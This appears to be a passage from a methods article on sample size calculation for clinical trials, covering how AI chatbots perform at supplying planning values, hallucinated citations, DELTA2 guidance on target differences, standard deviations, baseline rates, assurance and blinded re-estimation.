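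The published hazard ratio using Grok's prior is 2.71, suspiciously close to the result with an uninformative prior. Grok's prior put 95% of its weight between 0.89 and 1.28, and data on 28 patients cannot outweigh a prior that firm. Combining the two by the usual formula gives a hazard ratio of about 1.1. Most likely, the software did not apply the priors as described. If so, the study does not show whether the priors would have helped.

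The chatbot priors from Evans and colleagues show what might happen if someone used them to plan a trial, which the study did not do. The table uses the median of each chatbot's prior as the hazard ratio to detect, with equal arms, 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level.

| Chatbot | Median hazard ratio | Deaths the trial must observe |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 | About 170 |
| Gemini | 1.10 | About 3,500 |
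| Grok | 1.07 | About 6,800 |

All three values may look reasonable to a specialist, and Evans and colleagues doubt that three human experts would have agreed so well. The differences might be tolerable in an analysis, but they have an enormous effect on a sample size, because the calculation divides by the square of the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and that logarithm is close to zero for all but the first value.

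Models seem to get the direction of many effects right. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler, Hellton and colleagues, 2025) tested three chatbots on risk factors for heart disease and ingredients that affect the strength of concrete. The chatbots got the direction right for every variable but often got the size of the effect wrong. All three gave age a much stronger link with heart disease than it had in the data. They also expressed more confidence in their narrower priors, though for two of the three chatbots these fitted the heart disease data worse than their wider ones.

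Zou and Liu reached a similar conclusion. In physics and economics problems with known formulas, their model identified which variables mattered and in which direction, but it was unreliable about magnitudes. Across 18 further datasets, its estimates clearly improved small-sample predictions on six and clearly worsened them on four. An investigator may get a good answer from a model's memory about whether a drug is likely to raise or lower blood pressure, but calculating a sample size requires an estimate of how large the change will be.

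### Numbers found by searching

An assistant with web search can look for earlier trials instead of relying on memory. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how many of them chatbots find. They turned 20 recent Cochrane reviews into plain-language questions and asked three chatbots to list the original studies. They put each question to each chatbot twelve times, posing four times each as a patient, a clinician and a researcher.

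On average, one reply listed 39% of the studies in the matching review. ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 listed 63%, Claude Sonnet 5 listed 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro listed 17%. Users who presented themselves as researchers received slightly more complete lists than patients did. All 720 replies together listed 74% of the studies. Liu and colleagues used ordinary chat, and the slower "deep research" modes might do better.

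Missing trials bias an estimate when their results affect whether anyone can find them. If an assistant found a random 39% of the relevant trials, their average effect would be less precise but not systematically larger.

In the earlier example of a drug that lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the significant results averaged about 5 mmHg. If journals publish only those results, even a search that finds every published trial will give an estimate of about 5 mmHg. An investigator who plans for that difference will recruit 190 patients per arm and have only an even chance of detecting the real effect.

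Publication bias can also affect baseline rates. A trial is more likely to show a significant benefit if its control group happens to have unusually many events, so published control groups tend to have slightly inflated rates. This may be another reason the cardiovascular investigators studied by Olivier and colleagues usually assumed rates that were too high.

An incomplete search can add to publication bias or reduce it. After allowing for a study's age, citations and open access, Liu and colleagues found that doubling its sample size raised by 50% the odds that a chatbot would find it. Large trials usually overstate effects less than small ones, so finding them more often could partly offset the bias. But the researchers didn't compare the results of the studies that chatbots found with those of the studies they missed, so their data don't show which way the estimates would move.

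Search has greatly reduced invented references. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) turned search off and asked three models for 300 references on intensive care for brain injury and stroke. Of these, 55% contained an error and 28% did not exist. The share of invented references was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. With search on, Liu and colleagues matched more than 7,600 citations to real studies and could not trace 23, all of them from Claude. Another 3% contained errors such as a wrong year or author.

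Invented references are a particular risk in little-studied fields, where investigators are also most likely to lack a good estimate. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reviews of three psychiatric disorders. It invented 6% of its references on major depression but 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, which far fewer researchers have studied. A working link did not prove that a reference existed, because nearly two thirds of the invented references with a DOI linked to a real article about something else.

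These studies checked whether references exist but didn't check whether a chatbot copies the right number from them. An assistant can cite a genuine paper correctly and still take the wrong number from it. For example, a paper may report a standard deviation for blood pressure at the start of the trial, another for the change over twelve weeks, and a standard error for each.

Searching the web can make a model's estimate worse. In a small follow-up, Hobor and colleagues let four models search before answering. Estimates improved on only 40% of the matched questions, and on 25% of those about US health data. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's error roughly halved, but on so few questions that this could have been chance.

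The researchers suggest that search interferes with models that already know the subject well. That explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because Claude Sonnet had been less accurate than GPT-5.2 in the main test. Another possibility is that the exact statistics were not online, so the models found figures for similar groups and relied on them too heavily. The same could happen to an investigator who wants the standard deviation for patients over 80 and gets one from a trial in middle-aged adults. If an earlier trial has published the exact number needed, search should help more, but this experiment did not test that.

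### Simulated patients

An investigator with no data may ask an assistant to simulate some. Statisticians often simulate trials, especially when a design is too complicated for a formula, but they choose the standard deviation first and the computer generates patients to match. If an assistant draws 1,000 blood pressures from a distribution with a standard deviation of 12 mmHg, the simulated patients will have a standard deviation close to 12. Such a simulation can show how a trial would perform if 12 were right, but it provides no evidence that 12 is right.

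An assistant can also write out the imaginary patients' data directly. The standard deviation is then a guess, though the realistic numbers hide this, and it will probably be too small. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) warns that low variation in models' responses can inflate statistical significance, and advises researchers to adjust effect sizes for it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's code was less varied than the code it was trained on. Neither finding concerns patients, but the likely cause applies to them too. A model tends to generate probable text, so it will tend to produce too many typical patients and too few with very high or low readings.

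Even a moderate underestimate of the standard deviation has a large effect on the sample size. Suppose the simulated readings have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg and the true value is 12. For a target difference of 5 mmHg and 90% power, the formula gives 54 patients per arm instead of 122, which leaves the trial with about 58% power. The error also inflates the standardised effect size from 0.42 (5/12) to 0.63 (5/8).

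Having the assistant invent more patients does not improve its estimate of how much real patients vary. Ten thousand invented readings give a very precise estimate of how much the invented patients vary, but a reader who sees "n = 10,000" may trust them more than thirty real readings from a clinic.

### A range to check

The evidence supports using a supplied number as a starting range that someone will check, and that range should be much wider than the one the assistant offers. If the assistant suggests a standard deviation of 11 to 13 mmHg, widening it fourfold, the low end of Hobor and colleagues' typical range, gives 8 to 16 mmHg, or 54 to 216 patients per arm. Widening it tenfold gives 2 to 22 mmHg, which is too vague to be useful.

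A range of 54 to 216 patients per arm can still help with an early decision. Clinics that could recruit 250 per arm can reasonably keep working on the trial. If they could recruit only 130, the trial may or may not be possible, depending on the standard deviation, and they should find a better estimate of it before doing anything else.

A guess from memory can also help catch mistakes. If an investigator takes a standard error of 1.2 mmHg from an earlier paper and enters it as the standard deviation, an assistant that expects a value near 12 has good reason to question it. The guess only has to be the right order of magnitude, and if it is wrong, the investigator spends a few minutes checking.

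None of these studies supports using the assistant's number as the protocol's planning value. The models' intervals usually missed the truth, agreement between chatbots added little, and search results were incomplete. The planning value needs a source that others can inspect, such as a named trial or the clinic's own records. An assistant may help find that source, but someone should open the paper and confirm that the number is there, that it describes similar patients and that it is a standard deviation.

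## Finding a defensible value for each missing input

Where an investigator should look for a source depends on which input is missing, and so does the help an assistant can give.

### Two questions behind the target difference

The most detailed advice on the target difference is in the DELTA2 guidance by Cook and colleagues. UK research funders commissioned it because, according to the University of Oxford's *DELTA2 Project*, proposals with inappropriately large effect sizes were "not uncommon". *Practical help for specifying the target difference in sample size calculations* (Cook, Julious and Sones, 2019) reports that a search of 15 funding bodies' websites found little specific advice. DELTA2 is still in use, and the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* and the *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* both reproduce its list of what investigators should report.

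Cook and colleagues tell investigators to start with a literature search and to consider each candidate for the main outcome, without choosing one merely because it needs the fewest patients. Investigators should then ask what difference in that outcome would be important and what difference would be realistic. For instance, a fall of 1 mmHg in systolic pressure may be realistic but too small to justify taking a daily tablet.

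DELTA2 covers seven methods of answering these questions.

| Method | What it informs | How it works | Advice in DELTA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Importance | Links a change in the outcome to something patients or clinicians can already judge | Preferred |
| Opinion-seeking | Importance and realism | Asks patients, clinicians or other experts | Preferred for importance, recommended for realism |
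| Evidence review | Importance and realism | Uses earlier studies, ideally a systematic review of randomised trials | Recommended for realism |
| Health-economic | Importance | Weighs the health gained against its cost | No specific recommendation |
| Pilot study | Realism | Uses the difference observed in a small preliminary trial | Usually too small |
| Standardised effect size | Importance | Takes a fixed number of standard deviations | Last resort |
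| Distribution | Importance | Uses the measurement error or scatter of the scores | Do not use |

### What difference would matter

Researchers mostly use the anchor method for questionnaires. They ask patients after treatment whether they feel better, worse or the same, and calculate the average change in score among those who say "a little better". That average is one estimate of the minimal important difference.

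Blood pressure is harder, because few people can feel a change of 5 mmHg. Devji, Carrasco-Labra and Guyatt (2020), in *Mind the methods of determining minimal important differences*, list future events such as hospitalisation or death among the possible anchors. The blood-pressure investigators could use existing trial data to convert 5 mmHg into strokes and heart attacks avoided, then ask patients whether that benefit would justify a daily tablet and its side effects. Similarly, the investigators in an exercise trial quoted in the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* explained their target of 2.1 milligravity on a movement sensor in more familiar terms, as 10 to 15 minutes of brisk walking a day.

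Published minimal important differences can save a lot of time, but many are poor. Devji and colleagues collected 3,389 of them and judged that the anchor captured a small but important difference in only 43%. For 71%, the researchers did not report how closely the anchor correlated with the questionnaire, which is arguably the most important check. Researchers also used 86 different terms for the concept, so searching for any one term will miss many estimates.

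The estimates can also disagree widely. *Selecting the optimal MIC for five patient-reported outcome measures* (van Bruggen, Opperman and colleagues, 2026) applied a step-by-step selection method, developed by Wang, Djevji and colleagues (2023), to questionnaires for arm injuries. For one wrist score that runs from 0 to 100, published MICs ranged from 9.2 to 56.0. The researchers set aside three studies with weak methods. They also rejected the estimate of 56.0, because that study had compared patients with their condition on the day of the injury, and almost everyone improves from there. That left 11.5. An investigator who planned for 56.0 would recruit about one twenty-fourth as many patients as one who planned for 11.5. The 11.5 is the best value available, but it is not secure, because it comes from a single study that asked patients to recall their condition over a long period.

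A minimal important difference usually describes a change in one person, while the target difference compares two group averages. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg in half the patients and does nothing for the others, the average difference is 5 mmHg. Cook and colleagues caution that the difference that matters to an individual may not be the same as the difference that matters across a population, so investigators should consider both before putting the individual value into the sample size formula.

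If nobody has published a usable value, investigators can ask people through a panel, a survey or interviews. They should ask how large a benefit would have to be to make treatment worthwhile, and separately how large a benefit people expect. Otherwise, a clinician who is enthusiastic about the drug may answer the first question with the benefit they expect. It also makes sense to collect answers individually before any discussion, because the critical care clinicians surveyed by Ridgeon and colleagues disagreed widely.

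Few investigators use the health-economic method. One version sizes the trial to show that the treatment is worth its cost at a stated price for each unit of health. Another compares the value of the information from one more patient with the cost of recruiting that patient, so it needs no target difference. In a survey by the University of Aberdeen, only 38% of 180 trialists had heard of the method.

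The distribution method is easy to apply, but measurement error shows only whether a questionnaire can register a change, not whether a patient would care about it.

An assistant cannot settle what matters to patients, because that depends on how much benefit they would want in return for the drug's side effects and inconvenience. If an investigator asks for the patients' view, the assistant will write a plausible answer that no patient gave. It can still help by finding published values, extracting the wording of each anchor question, and drafting interview questions in plain language. A person must then confirm that the anchor reflects a small change and that the scale is the right one. Devji and colleagues mention an arthritis pain score that can run from 0 to 20 or from 0 to 100, so a difference of 10 on the longer scale equals 2 on the shorter one.

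### What difference is realistic

The best evidence about what a drug might do is a systematic review of randomised trials of the same drug or a close relative. Publication bias and small, poorly run trials can inflate the average effect. Patients in the earlier trials may also have been sicker than those in the planned trial, or taken a higher dose.

Investigators often cite earlier studies without considering these differences. Wong (2023), in *Minimum important difference is minimally important in sample size calculations*, examined 30 recent protocols. Sixteen based the expected benefit on earlier studies, but only two discussed whether those results should apply to the new trial. Eight gave no source at all.

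Trials that were published whatever their results provide a useful check on target effect sizes. Rothwell, Julious and Cooper (2018), in *A study of target effect sizes in randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 107 such trials, all publicly funded in the UK. The median target was 0.30 standard deviations and the median observed difference was 0.11. They seem to have ignored the direction of each difference, so the typical benefit was probably even smaller. About half of the trials reported using an evidence review to choose the target, a fifth reported no method, and none reported using an anchor.

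In the running example, 0.11 standard deviations is 1.3 mmHg, while the target of 5 mmHg is 0.42 standard deviations. The target could still be right, since the trials covered many kinds of treatment, but the investigators need a specific reason to expect so large an effect, such as results for related drugs. An assistant can tabulate those results with the dose, population and date of each trial, but someone who knows the drug has to decide which trials are relevant.

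### When importance and realism disagree

Wong argues that the sample size calculation should use only the realistic difference. A trial's power depends on the drug's true effect, so a target far from that effect gives a meaningless sample size. Suppose the best estimate of the benefit is 4 units and a benefit of 1 unit would be important. Wong would plan for 4, because planning for 1 would require 16 times as many patients. If the benefit had to reach 8 units to be important, Wong would abandon the trial.

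Wong also points out that a trial sized for the minimal important difference can give a significant result without proving an important benefit. With 80% power, an observed difference 0.7 times the minimal important difference is enough for significance. Even if the true benefit equals the minimal important difference, the chance that the whole 95% confidence interval lies above it is just 2.5%.

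Parker and Cook (2023), in *The importance of clinical importance when determining the target difference*, reply that nobody knows the true effect, and that there would be no reason to run the trial if they did. In their view, a sample size calculation addresses whether the trial will probably detect a difference of a given size if the drug produces one that large. They add that recruiting extra patients to detect a difference too small to matter may be unethical. In a later letter, Wong (2023) clarifies that the minimal important difference is relevant to deciding whether a trial should go ahead, but not to calculating its size. Cook and Parker (2024), in *Response to Letter from Wong on determining the target difference*, still disagree with Wong's approach but accept several of the practical points.

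The practical disagreement seems smaller than the exchange suggests. If patients want at least 5 mmHg and the drug can realistically achieve only 3, Wong would not run the trial, and Parker and Cook would object that a 5 mmHg target is unrealistic. The choice is harder if the realistic estimate is above 5 mmHg, say 8. Planning for 8 requires only 48 patients per arm, but the trial would have about 53% power if the drug achieved 5. Planning for 5 requires 122 per arm and gives adequate power for either effect. DELTA2 allows either approach. Since investigators' estimates have so often been optimistic, the larger trial looks like the better choice if enough patients are available.

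### Why a pilot's observed effect is a poor target

The pilot study was the best-known method in the Aberdeen survey, familiar to 90% of the trialists. Pilots are appealing because they test the same drug in the same clinics as the planned trial, but they are usually far too small to measure a treatment effect.

Suppose the drug lowers pressure by 5 mmHg, the standard deviation is 12 mmHg, and the investigators run a pilot with 20 patients per arm. The standard error of the observed difference is 12 × √(2/20), or 3.8 mmHg. About one pilot in four would show a difference above 7.6 mmHg. Investigators who used that difference as their target would recruit at most 53 patients per arm, and the main trial would have no more than about 57% power. Another one in four would show a difference below 2.4 mmHg, which implies more than 500 patients per arm. About one in eleven would show no benefit, and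 the investigators might give up on an effective drug.

The bias gets worse if investigators proceed only after an encouraging pilot. Among pilots with an observed difference of at least 5 mmHg, the average is about 8 mmHg. Planning the trial around that average again gives 48 patients per arm and roughly even odds of detecting the real effect.

Wong thinks it would still be counterproductive to ignore a pilot's result, and investigators can reasonably weigh it with other evidence. In this example it would carry little weight, because if the pilot's estimate were exactly 5 mmHg, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 13 mmHg, which rules out very few of the effects anyone would have considered.

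### The standard deviation

The best source for a standard deviation is a group of completed trials that match the planned study in outcome, patient population, measurement method, time point and analysis.

It is easy to take the standard deviation from the wrong time point. Many trials admit only patients whose blood pressure falls within a set range, such as 140 to 160 mmHg. If readings are spread evenly across that range, the standard deviation at entry is only 5.8 mmHg, but the readings will have spread out again by week 12. An investigator who took the entry figure from the first table of such a paper would calculate only 29 patients per arm.

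The right standard deviation also depends on whether the trial compares final readings or changes from baseline. If readings at the start and end each have a standard deviation of 12 mmHg and correlate at 0.7, the standard deviation of the change is 12 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)), or 9.3 mmHg. Using that figure for a trial that compares final readings would cut the sample from the required 122 per arm to 73. At a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the change is 14.2 mmHg, and the same mistake would make the sample too large.

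If several trials qualify, the investigator can pool them by averaging the squared standard deviations, giving larger trials more weight:

s² = Σ(Nᵢ − 2)sᵢ² / Σ(Nᵢ − 2)

Here Nᵢ is the number of patients in two-arm trial i, and sᵢ is the standard deviation within its arms. Suppose three trials with 200, 120 and 80 patients found standard deviations of 11, 12 and 14 mmHg. The pooled value is 11.9 mmHg. But if the new trial's clinics most resemble those in the third trial, 14 mmHg is a better planning value, and each arm needs 165 patients.

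Clinic records are the next place to look. They describe the right patients and are often plentiful, but routine readings may vary more than trial readings because trial staff usually follow a fixed procedure and average several measurements. The investigator should include only patients who would qualify for the trial.

A pilot is a reasonable source for the standard deviation if it is all the investigators have. Cook and colleagues reject pilots as a source for treatment effects but recommend them for standard deviations, because even a small group gives some idea of how much patients vary. In a pilot with 20 patients per arm and an observed standard deviation of 12 mmHg, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 9.8 to 15.5 mmHg. That is still wide enough that the main trial could need anywhere from 81 to 202 patients per arm.

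Investigators who plan for exactly 12 have a slightly better than even chance of assuming too little variation. They can allow for this by planning for an upper confidence limit:

σ_upper = s × √(df / χ²)

Here s is the pilot's standard deviation, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the total number of patients minus one for each arm, or 38. The χ² (chi-squared) term comes from the distribution that describes how squared standard deviations vary by chance between samples. For an 80% upper limit, it is the 20th percentile of that distribution, about 30.5 for 38 degrees of freedom. The upper limit is therefore 12 × √(38/30.5), or about 13.4 mmHg, which raises the required sample from 122 to 151 patients per arm.

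| Patients per arm in the pilot | Observed standard deviation (mmHg) | 80% upper limit (mmHg) | Patients per arm in the main trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 14.2 | 170 |
| 20 | 12 | 13.4 | 151 |
| 50 | 12 | 12.8 | 138 |

If investigators follow this rule routinely, about 80% of their trials will have at least the planned power to detect the target difference. A 95% limit would raise that share but require 185 patients per arm. Neither limit accounts for the possibility that the pilot clinic's patients are unusually alike.

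This allowance can be well worth making. In a hip trial quoted in the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the investigators assumed a standard deviation of 14 points, found 18 at a planned interim check, and had to raise the sample from 120 to 214. Parker and Cook also advise conservative values for inputs like the standard deviation, though they acknowledge that this isn't feasible for many trials. Being conservative about several inputs at once can more than double the sample. With a standard deviation of 12, a target of 5 mmHg and 10% dropout, the trial has to recruit 136 patients per arm, compared with 295 if those values are 13.4, 4 mmHg and 20%.

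### Reading a standard error as a standard deviation

Many papers report a standard error or a confidence interval instead of a standard deviation. An assistant can do the conversions, where n is the number of patients in a group:

- From the standard error of one group's average: SD = SE × √n
- From a 95% confidence interval for one group's average: SD = √n × (upper − lower) / 3.92
- From a 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups: SD = (upper − lower) / (3.92 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

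If a trial with 100 patients per arm reports a standard error of 1.2 mmHg for each arm's average, the standard deviation is 1.2 × √100, or 12 mmHg. If its confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 7.3 mmHg, the third formula gives 11.9 mmHg. If the published analysis adjusted for patients' starting values, the third formula gives the smaller standard deviation left after adjustment, which suits the new trial only if its analysis will make the same adjustment.

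If the assistant misses the label and enters 1.2 as the standard deviation, the formula returns 2 patients per arm instead of 122. In general, this mistake divides the sample size by the number of patients in the group the standard error came from, here 100.

Nobody would run a trial with 2 patients per arm, so someone would probably notice this mistake. It is harder to spot when the source is small and the target difference is modest. With a target of 2 mmHg and a standard deviation of 12, the trial needs 757 patients per arm. The standard error from a group of 20 patients would be 2.7 mmHg, and entering that as the standard deviation gives 38 per arm. Many real trials are that size, but this one would have about 11% power.

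Whoever checks the paper should read the column heading and footnote to see which quantity the authors reported, and confirm the units, group size and time point.

### The baseline rate

Investigators can usually choose between three sources for a baseline rate.

| Source | What speaks for it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Control arms of recent trials | Similar entry rules, a clear definition of the event and careful follow-up | Care may have improved since, and published rates may be slightly high |
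| Registries | Large numbers of ordinary patients, often from recent years | They include patients whom the trial would exclude, and may define the event differently |
| Local records | The same clinics and current care | They contain few events and can miss those treated elsewhere |

The best starting point for a baseline rate is usually the control arm of a recent trial with nearly the same entry rules. If there isn't one, a registry is a good alternative as long as the investigator can restrict it to eligible patients. The investigator can then use local records to check whether the rate is plausible for the clinics involved.

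Eligibility rules can greatly change an event rate. Suppose 18% of patients in a registry have an event within a year, but the rate is 32% among the three in ten with severe kidney disease and 12% among the others. Many trials exclude people with severe kidney disease. An investigator who excluded them but planned for a rate of 18% would make the same error described earlier, in which power fell from 80% to about 60%.

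Improving care can do the same. If an 18% rate falls by 4% of its value each year, it reaches 12% after ten years. The relevant gap runs from the middle of the old trial's recruitment to the middle of the new one's, which is often much longer than the time since publication.

The treatment may also help only some patients. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes a trial whose investigators expected 15% of patients on standard care to die or go into hospital within a year. They hoped for a reduction of 7.5% among patients with cardiac dysfunction, about a third of the total, and concluded that the overall rate would fall to 9%. That would follow if these patients had 80% of all events and the treatment halved their rate, but the quoted passage doesn't state this assumption. If events were equally common in all patients and the reduction was 7.5 percentage points, the overall rate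 would fall only to 12.5%. The trial would then need about 8,000 patients instead of the 1,070 in the protocol.

Local records are often too sparse to give a precise baseline rate. If 30 of a clinic's 200 patients had an event last year, the rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 21%. To detect a treatment that prevents two in every nine events with 80% power, a trial would need 2,300 patients per arm if the true rate is 11% and 1,100 if it is 21%. The lower end of the range is therefore the cautious choice when the investigator expects a relative reduction like this one. If the investigator instead expects a fixed reduction in percentage points, the cautious choice is the value in the range closest to 50%.

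An assistant can find candidate trials and extract their event rates, though it will probably miss some trials. Dobler and colleagues tested extraction by giving ChatGPT two papers on early breast cancer and asking for the share of patients whose disease had returned in the same breast within ten years. GPT-4o was right in all 20 attempts on one paper and 17 of 20 on the other, where it answered 22% instead of 11.9% the other three times. Without its reasoning and web search settings, o4-mini was right on the second paper only twice in ten attempts, and once returned results from a different study.

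Both models are old, but the mistake shows what a person needs to check. If a treatment prevents a quarter of events and the baseline rate is 22%, a trial needs 806 patients per arm for 80% power. At the correct rate of 11.9%, it needs 1,654, so the smaller trial would have only an even chance of detecting the benefit. Someone should confirm that the figure refers to the right event, patients and length of follow-up, and check whether it describes everyone in the study or only a subgroup.

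### Dropout and clustering

Dropout rates should come from trials with similar patients, visits and length of follow-up. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* includes a good example from a surgical trial. Based on earlier trials in the same series, the investigators expected to have outcomes for only 60% of patients at four months, so they raised the sample from 676 to 1,128. They also explained why patients would be missing, and noted that their outcome measure could account for those who died. An assistant can extract the numbers of patients assigned and analysed from each earlier report, but a person must check whether patients left the study or only stopped the treatment.

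Allowances for different kinds of loss can overlap. The exercise trial with the movement sensor needed 202 participants and allowed for 20% loss to follow-up and 20% non-compliance. Its total of 338 suggests that the investigators added the two percentages. If the losses were independent, 316 would have been enough.

For trials that randomise whole clinics, the intracluster correlation should come from earlier clustered trials with the same outcome and a similar kind of cluster. Estimates from only a few clinics are very imprecise. With 20 patients per clinic, a correlation of 0.02 raises the blood-pressure trial from 122 to 169 patients per arm, and a correlation of 0.10 raises it to 354. Cook and colleagues also ask investigators to consider how much clinics vary in size. At a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 238 patients per arm if the clinics are the same size, but about 269 if the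 standard deviation of their sizes is half the average. An assistant can search for published correlations, and a person should check that each one is for the same outcome and level of clustering. Patients of one doctor may resemble each other more than patients of one hospital.

### A provenance table for the running example

Investigators can record all of this in one table and keep it with the sample size. The example below uses invented sources for the blood-pressure trial. It assumes that the investigators relied on their pilot for the standard deviation because they had no comparable trials. The last column shows the power when one input changes and the others stay at their planning values.

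| Input | Planning value | Source | What a person checked | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance level | 5%, two-sided | Convention | The analysis plan uses the same test | Not applicable |
| Power | 90% | Convention | The funder accepts it | At 80%, 113 patients per arm would be enough |
| Target difference | 5 mmHg | Interviews with 15 patients and 5 clinicians; two trials of related drugs observed 4 and 6 mmHg | The investigator ran the interviews and read both trial reports | 74% power if the true difference is 4 mmHg |
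| Standard deviation | 13.4 mmHg | 80% upper limit from a pilot with 20 patients per arm and a standard deviation of 12 mmHg at week 12 | The statistician recalculated it from the pilot data | 83% power if the true value is 15 mmHg |
| Dropout | 10% | An earlier 12-week trial, found by the assistant, in which 24 of 240 patients had no final reading | The investigator confirmed both numbers in the report | 86% power if 20% drop out |
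| Sample size | 151 per arm for analysis, 168 recruited | Standard formula for two means | The statistician repeated it in other software | See the rows above |

The source column has to be specific enough for a stranger to find the number. "Previous literature" and "AI-assisted estimate" are too vague. If the only source is an assistant that suggested 12 mmHg from memory, the standard deviation is still a missing input, and the investigators need a design that does not depend on knowing it.

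## Designing the trial when an input stays uncertain

Investigators who can't estimate an input precisely can still choose a design that works for several possible values. They can compare sample sizes across scenarios, average the power over their beliefs about the drug's effect, measure the missing quantity during the trial, or run a smaller study first. Which option helps depends on which input is uncertain.

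### A table of scenarios

The simplest replacement for a single number is a table. This one gives the patients needed per arm in the blood-pressure trial, at 90% power.

| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 12 mmHg | Standard deviation 15 mmHg |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mmHg | 122 | 190 |
| 4 mmHg | 190 | 296 |
| 3 mmHg | 337 | 526 |

The columns show possible values of a quantity that nobody knows yet. The rows are partly a choice, because the investigators decide which difference the trial should be able to detect. If patients and clinicians have agreed that 5 mmHg is the smallest benefit worth having, only the top row matters, and the trial needs between 122 and 190 patients per arm. The lower rows matter if a smaller benefit would still be worthwhile.

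A second table shows what the investigators would get from a trial of a given size.

| True standard deviation | True difference | Power with 122 per arm | Power with 190 per arm | Power with 296 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mmHg | 5 mmHg | 90% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 12 mmHg | 4 mmHg | 74% | 90% | 98% |
| 12 mmHg | 3 mmHg | 50% | 68% | 86% |
| 15 mmHg | 5 mmHg | 74% | 90% | 98% |
| 15 mmHg | 4 mmHg | 55% | 74% | 90% |
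| 15 mmHg | 3 mmHg | 35% | 50% | 68% |

With 190 patients per arm, the trial has at least 90% power to detect a 5 mmHg difference whichever standard deviation is right. If the proposal reports both 122 and 190, rather than 122 alone, a funder can see that the extra 68 patients per arm maintain that power under the larger standard deviation.

Suppose the clinics can recruit only 130 patients per arm and the standard deviation may well be 15 mmHg. Raising the target difference to 6.0 mmHg would bring the calculated sample size down to 130 per arm, but that is working backwards from the budget again. It is more honest to keep the 5 mmHg target and report that 130 per arm gives 92% power if the standard deviation is 12 and 77% if it is 15. The investigators can then look for more clinics or argue that 77% is acceptable. New information about what patients value would be a good reason to change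 the target, but a limit on recruitment is not.

### Assurance

A scenario table doesn't show how likely each row is. In *Assurance in clinical trial design*, O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005) proposed averaging power, which assumes a single true difference, over a probability distribution of possible true differences. They called the result assurance, which is the chance of a significant result given what the investigators believe about the drug.

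Suppose the investigators think there is a 25% chance that the true difference is 3 mmHg, a 50% chance that it is 5 and a 25% chance that it is 7. With 122 patients per arm and a standard deviation of 12, the power is 50%, 90% and over 99% respectively. The weighted average is 82%, lower than the 90% power at 5 mmHg, because power can rise by at most 10 percentage points if the drug does better than expected but can fall much further if it does worse.

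Beliefs about a drug rarely fit three values, so statisticians usually use a continuous distribution. If the true difference follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and SE is the trial's standard error, then

assurance = Φ[(m − 1.960 × SE) / √(s² + SE²)]

where Φ converts a distance along the normal curve into a probability. The observed difference varies for two reasons, doubt about the drug (s²) and chance in the trial (SE²), and the formula adds the two.

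In the running example, setting m = 5 and s = 2 puts 95% of the probability between about 1 and 9 mmHg. The standard error is 1.54 mmHg, so an observed difference must exceed 3.01 mmHg to be significant. The combined spread is √(4 + 2.36), or 2.52. Dividing 5 − 3.01 by 2.52 gives 0.79, which corresponds to an assurance of 78%. Uncertainty about the standard deviation lowers assurance further, to 73% if 12 and 15 mmHg are equally likely.

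Reaching 90% assurance with a standard deviation of 12 would take about 250 patients per arm, roughly twice as many as the power calculation gives. The investigators needn't recruit that many, because many of the extra patients would help detect effects smaller than anyone was looking for. Even with 122 per arm, nearly four in ten significant results would come from a drug whose true effect was below 5 mmHg. Assurance is more useful for deciding whether a trial is worth running than for setting its size.

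For some distributions of the drug's effect, no sample size gives the desired assurance. If the investigators' distribution for the reduction in blood pressure has a mean of 2 mmHg and a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, there is a 25% chance that the drug does nothing or raises blood pressure. Assurance then cannot exceed 75%, and an assistant asked for the sample size that gives 90% should answer that none exists.

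Assurance is only as reliable as the distribution used to calculate it. Language models tend to give ranges that are far too narrow, which brings the calculated assurance close to ordinary power. The table shows how the width of the range affects assurance with 122 patients per arm.

| Mean of the distribution | Standard deviation of the distribution | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mmHg | 0.5 mmHg | 89% |
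| 5 mmHg | 1 mmHg | 86% |
| 5 mmHg | 2 mmHg | 78% |
| 5 mmHg | 4 mmHg | 68% |
| 3 mmHg | 2 mmHg | 50% |

If an assistant suggests a 95% range of 4 to 6 mmHg, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 mmHg, it would report an assurance of 89%. With a range four times as wide, the assurance falls to 78%.

An optimistic mean does more damage, since lowering it from 5 to 3 mmHg cuts assurance to 50%. Investigators have often expected larger treatment effects than their trials later showed, so the mean deserves closer scrutiny. An assurance of 89% based on an invented distribution is probably worse than a plain power calculation, because it appears to account for uncertainty.

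### Measuring the standard deviation during the trial

If the standard deviation is unknown, the trial's own patients can supply it. In blinded sample size re-estimation, a statistician recalculates the sample size part-way through from pooled data, without looking at the difference between groups. For the blood-pressure trial, it works like this:

1. Before recruitment, the investigators write the rule into the protocol. They will start with a target of 122 patients per arm, check the standard deviation once 120 patients in total have a week-12 reading, and never go above 220 per arm.
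2. At the check, the statistician receives the 120 readings without treatment labels and calculates their standard deviation.
3. The statistician puts that value into the original formula and keeps the 5 mmHg target, the 5% significance level and the 90% power.
4. If the pooled standard deviation is 15 mmHg, the target rises from 122 to 190 per arm. If it is 12 or less, the target stays at 122.
5. The clinics recruit to the new target, and the statistician compares the arms once, at the end.

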